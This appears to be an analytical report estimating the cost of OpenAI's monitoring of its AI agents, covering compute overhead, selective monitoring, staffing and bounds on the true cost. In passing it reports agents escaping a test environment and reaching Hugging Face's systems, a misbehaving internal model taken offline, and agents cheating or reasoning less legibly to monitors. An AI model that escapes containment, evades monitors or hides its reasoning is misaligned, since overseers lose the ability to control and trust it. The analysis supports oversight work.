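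OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute (compute used to run a model rather than train it) that the system monitors. The overhead varies substantially between kinds of work. The Next Web reported that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring, though OpenAI's post doesn't mention billing.

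The 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, a Spanish article, turned it into 20% of AI companies' resources, which the article itself corrects. The overhead for the whole company is

20% × share of the company's compute that the monitoring covers

The last column of this table applies the formula to a hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute.

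| Share of compute covered | Company-wide overhead | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $0.2 billion |
| 30% | 6% | $0.6 billion |
| 100% | 20% | $2 billion |

OpenAI hasn't said what share its monitoring covers. In August it required monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and for all other tool use by Astra. By 18 November it was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external deployments, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The row that applies to OpenAI is therefore probably further down the table than it was in August, unless OpenAI has also made the monitoring cheaper.

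Epoch AI estimates that inference took about $1.8 billion of OpenAI's roughly $6 billion of compute spending in 2024. Monitoring all of that inference would have added roughly 6% to total compute spending. Inference's share may be quite different now that agents do so much of the company's own work. Reinforcement learning is also harder to count, because only part of it is inference. If a training run uses 60% of its compute to generate answers and the rest to update the weights, monitoring adds 12% to the run's compute.

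The overhead can also feel much larger to the teams whose work is covered. If the developer in the table has 100 units of compute and can't get more, 30 units of covered work may have to shrink to 25 to fit 5 units of monitoring. Those 5 units are 5% of the developer's compute but a sixth of what those teams had.

### Monitoring only the riskiest tasks

An expensive safeguard can be affordable if used only where a mistake could be catastrophic. If 0.1% of tasks get 100 times the usual compute, and all tasks are the same size, total compute rises by only 9.9%. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute of the work it covers, as at OpenAI, monitoring only the riskiest 1% of the work would add 0.2% to the total. A rival with no safeguards would gain very little from that difference.

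The arithmetic is right, but risky tasks may well be larger than average, since an agent can do more damage in a long task than in a short one. If the risky 0.1% of tasks normally use 1% of the compute, giving them 100 times as much roughly doubles the developer's total compute.

The developer must also know which tasks are risky. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run that used tools. The July attack began elsewhere, in internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

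Selective monitoring saves much less if the developer misjudges which work is riskiest. Suppose the developer in the table expects incidents to cost it $1 billion a year, and monitoring halves the loss from any work it covers. If the riskiest 1% of the work accounts for 90% of the expected loss, monitoring it costs $20 million and saves $450 million. Monitoring everything else would cost $1.98 billion and save $50 million. But if the developer sorts the work badly and the monitored 1% accounts for only 10% of the expected loss, monitoring it saves $50 million, which still exceeds the $20 million cost but misses the other $450 million that monitoring all the work would save.

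So the argument is a good reply to the claim that competition makes all costly safeguards impossible, but it gives little reason to expect narrow monitoring to be enough. OpenAI's system is selective in a different way. Like Anthropic's newer misuse filters, it runs a cheap check on all the covered work and passes only suspicious cases to more expensive systems. The 20% figure presumably includes the savings from that design.

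### What the compute displaces

The dollar figures in the table value compute at what the developer pays for it, but the compute may be worth much more in its best alternative use. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue from paying users after paying for the servers they used, so each dollar spent on that compute brought in about $3.33 of revenue.

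At that rate, if the $0.6 billion of monitoring in the middle row took machines away from paying customers, the developer would lose $2 billion of sales and still pay for the machines. The true loss is probably smaller, since some of the machines might otherwise have stood idle and the customers turned away would be the ones willing to pay least.

The cost of monitoring one researcher's agents is smaller and easier to picture. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000. Monitoring at 20% would add $120 a day for the typical researcher, or $30,000 over 250 working days. If the $600 is at customers' prices and the 70% margin applies, the compute for that monitoring costs $9,000. Even $30,000 is 3% of the $1 million a year assumed earlier for a technical employee,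 so a developer is unlikely to give up monitoring its researchers' agents to save money.

### Should customers or research give up the compute?

Gan models a regulated developer that needs more compute for safety and can take it from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from research maintains current service but delays both better models and the day when the research is finished and its machines are free for other work. Gan measures both losses by how much service customers give up.

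The model starts with 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, capability research takes 18 months to reach its endpoint, an AI system that outperforms top human experts, and then releases its compute. Whether taking compute from customers or from research reduces risk more per unit of lost service depends mainly on how much of the released compute can serve customers. If all of it can, customers' share jumps to 95%, so any delay in research loses them a lot of service, and taking compute from customers reduces risk by about a third more per unit of lost service. If none of it can, customers' share stays at 45%, delay loses them little service, and taking compute from research is better by about the same margin. The two options are equal when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute.

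Two other conditions favour taking the compute from research. First, research speed may depend only weakly on compute. In the model, halving research's share slows progress to 71% of its previous speed, rather than 50%, and delays the endpoint by 4.1 months. Second, customers may already have little compute, so that each further cut hurts them more. Gan finds that the developer loses less by taking compute from research in every case where research has more than about 64% of it. Anthropic would be above that level if at least 73% of its compute spending were outside customer service, which is a doubtful reading of its accounts, and if nearly all of that spending went to research.

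Under the model's formulas, if monitoring took 6% of all compute, taking those six percentage points from research would delay the endpoint by about three weeks, while taking them from customers would cut the value of their service by about 7% throughout the 18 months.

These results come from a calibrated scenario, not from measurements of any company. Gan takes the main numbers, including a 75% chance of losing control of AI at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says of the resulting figures that "they are not estimates". The model also concerns safety research, which produces lasting knowledge, while monitoring protects a developer only while it runs. Because the model measures lost service instead of lost profit, it can help identify which use of compute a developer should cut, but not the private cost of cutting it.

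### What adoption after an incident implies

OpenAI's decision to adopt the new monitoring puts an upper limit on what the company expected it to cost, by the keep-or-drop inequality. How to read that limit depends on OpenAI's alternatives, and for much of the work being monitored, the realistic alternative was to stop. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had already taken one misbehaving internal model offline while it built new safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed them one by one to decide which could safely resume.

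Suppose a research project uses $100 million of compute and produces results worth $150 million, and monitoring adds $20 million to the cost. If the company has ruled out running the project unmonitored, it gains $30 million by running it with monitoring instead of stopping it. It would accept monitoring at any cost below $50 million, however little harm the monitoring prevents. Its decision to pay for monitoring therefore doesn't show that the monitoring prevents at least $20 million of harm.

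OpenAI was already paying for some monitoring before the attack. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes an earlier system that reviewed tens of millions of records of internal coding agents' work. So the company thought limited monitoring was worth its cost even without a public disaster, and extended it only after the attack. If the old system covered 10% of compute and the new one covers 30%, both at 20% overhead, total overhead rose from 2% to 6%, and the attack explains at most that increase of four percentage points.

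OpenAI has published some evidence about the benefit. When it replayed the July attack with the new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The designers already knew what that attack looked like, so a new incident in September was a fairer test. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes of a model reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

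Neither result shows how often serious incidents would happen without monitoring, so the benefit in dollars is still a guess. Monitoring that costs $0.6 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented about three $2 billion incidents every ten years.

### What outside tests would miss

Customers can't see a developer's internal agents, so testing the public product can't show what it costs to monitor them. OpenAI now monitors many external deployments too, but a speed test would detect this monitoring only if the model had to wait for it, as with misuse filters.

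Outsiders would have a better chance if they counted interruptions, such as the ones OpenAI expects from Astra's launch safeguards. If a safeguard paused 1% of half-hour jobs for ten minutes each, the average job would take only six seconds longer, which normal variation would hide. But a tester who ran 300 harmless jobs would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pause. The tester would still need to know that the safeguard caused the pause, rather than a crowded server.

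Other methods help even less. No law sets a size threshold for monitoring agents or offers a substitute with a known price. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in August. Even if it had, a change in their price wouldn't have isolated the cost of monitoring, because OpenAI announced the monitoring together with a pause in training.

### Security, staff and banks

Any large technology company watches its networks for intruders, whether or not it worries about its own AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. That tool belongs in the commercial baseline. If the developer in the table dropped its $0.6 billion agent monitoring and had to spend $0.1 billion more on ordinary security, the incremental cost of monitoring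 agents would be $0.5 billion.

The missed warnings also show that an alert is little use unless someone acts on it, and OpenAI's 20% figure doesn't include the people who respond. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI calls its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Listing the tasks involved gives a rough cost for monitoring AI agents. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, so covering three teams takes 15, who would cost $15 million a year at $1 million each. If ten false alarms a year each stop a job for 12 hours, and the idle machines cost $50,000 an hour, that adds $6 million. The total of $21 million is small compared with $0.6 billion of compute, and some of these people would be on duty anyway to deal with faults and intruders.

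Banks look for money laundering in a similar way. Software flags unusual payments, and employees investigate them. In 2020 the GAO reviewed 11 American banks and found that the direct cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules was about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest banks and less than 1% at the largest. Those figures include the cost of checking customers' identities, so monitoring payments alone cost less.

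The percentages would be a poor guide to an AI developer's costs, because a payment record is a few lines long, while the record of an agent's work may run to many thousands of words, which a large model has to read. Banks are a better guide to the cost of handling alerts, which depends on how many false alarms the software raises and how long a person takes to dismiss each one. An estimate would need the cost per alert, which an overall percentage doesn't give.

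### Costs outside the 20%

Introducing the monitoring also took time. OpenAI says it used the two-week pause in training partly to extend the monitoring and partly to strengthen its research systems, so the cost of the pause is shared between the two.

A larger cost may come from how developers build their models. Monitoring works better when a model writes out its reasoning in words a monitor can read, but a model that doesn't may be cheaper to run. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion article, says that Astra reportedly does some of its reasoning without writing it out, for efficiency. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that a design change in OpenAI's models seems to make them more capable and may make their reasoning less transparent.

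If the less readable design saved 15% of a model's compute (an invented figure), a developer that kept the readable one would use about 18% more compute for the same work. Adding 20% for monitoring would bring the total to 41% more than for an unmonitored model with the less readable design. If the reports about OpenAI's choice are right, the company expected fully readable reasoning to cost it more than the easier monitoring was worth.

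Monitoring may also bring in money. Records of agents cheating or hiding their uncertainty can help a developer train more reliable agents, which customers would also want. OpenAI says it uses what it learns from its models' behaviour when training models. Outsiders have no figure for any resulting profit.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it measures | Kind of figure | Likely error | Data it needs |
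|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped practices | Cost against benefit and penalty | Lower bound | Too high if the company had another reason to stop | Value of the benefit and penalty |
| Kept or adopted practices | The same | Upper bound | Far too high, especially after an incident | The same, and the realistic alternative |
| Loopholes | Marginal cost of meeting a rule | Point, or a lower bound at a cap | Too low if the loophole has hidden drawbacks | Price of the loophole |
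| Size thresholds | Cost that a law adds | Point | Too low for the practice as a whole | Many firms near the threshold |
| Share prices | Change in expected profit | Point, with a wide margin | Too low if investors expected the news | A surprise on a known date |
| Public tests | Refusals, delays and lost ability | Point for each effect | Too low for total cost, too high for refusals on difficult prompts | The same model with and without the safeguard |
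| Disclosed spending and staffing | Money and compute | Point | Too low if the practice delays products, too high if the work has other purposes | Totals, and what each percentage refers to |
| Displaced compute | Opportunity cost | Upper bound, if all of it could have been sold | Too high if some machines were idle | Profit on compute and spare capacity |
| Task lists | Staff time and fees | Point | Too low for delays, often too high for new technology | Tasks, hours and wages |
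| Other industries | Cost of similar work | Rough point | Either way | Similar fixed costs, technology, number of firms and enforcement |

The point estimates all depend on assumptions, and an analyst can turn one into a range by trying the lowest and highest plausible values.

### Combining the bounds

Before combining bounds, an analyst has to express them in the same terms. They should all cover the same practice over the same period, use the same baseline, and measure either gross or net cost. If several bounds then apply to the same total,

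highest lower bound ≤ true cost ≤ lowest upper bound

For the developer in the table, an analyst might estimate the gross cost of one year's agent monitoring, compared with ordinary security alone. The analyst is confident that monitoring uses at least 10% of the developer's compute, a share that costs $200 million, and that without monitoring, ordinary security would need at most $50 million more. The lower bound for compute is therefore $150 million, if the machines would otherwise have been in use. Staff on duty add at least $15 million. Because this is a separate expense, the analyst can add it to the compute figure to get a lower bound of $165 million.

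For the upper bound, the analyst estimates that coverage is at most 30%, so displaced sales and staff together cost at most about $2 billion. The developer chose to adopt the monitoring, and the analyst thinks its benefits and the avoided penalties were worth at most $1.2 billion, which gives a second upper bound. The lower bound of the two applies, so the cost is between $165 million and $1.2 billion. Averaging them to get $1.6 billion would widen the range unnecessarily.

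Suppose a second analyst thinks the benefits and avoided penalties were worth at most $100 million. This upper bound is below the lower bound of $165 million, so at least one assumption must be false. The monitoring may cover less than 10% of compute, or cost less than 20% of the work it covers. The machines may have been idle. The developer may fear incidents more than the analyst believed, or it may have had no choice but to monitor or stop the work. Averaging the two bounds would hide the mistake. It is better to start with the assumption that is easiest to check, which here is probably the coverage, since OpenAI has published several statements about what it monitors.

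Bounds that agree can still be wrong. If an analyst is 90% sure of the lower bound and 90% sure of the upper one, the chance that both hold may be as low as 80%. With five such bounds, it may be as low as 50%. An analyst who gathers many upper bounds and keeps only the lowest also tends to pick one that is too low. Removing the tightest bound and recalculating shows how much the range depends on it. If the top of the developer's range then rises from $1.2 billion to $2 billion, the $1.2 billion limit depends entirely on one guess about how much the developer fears an incident.
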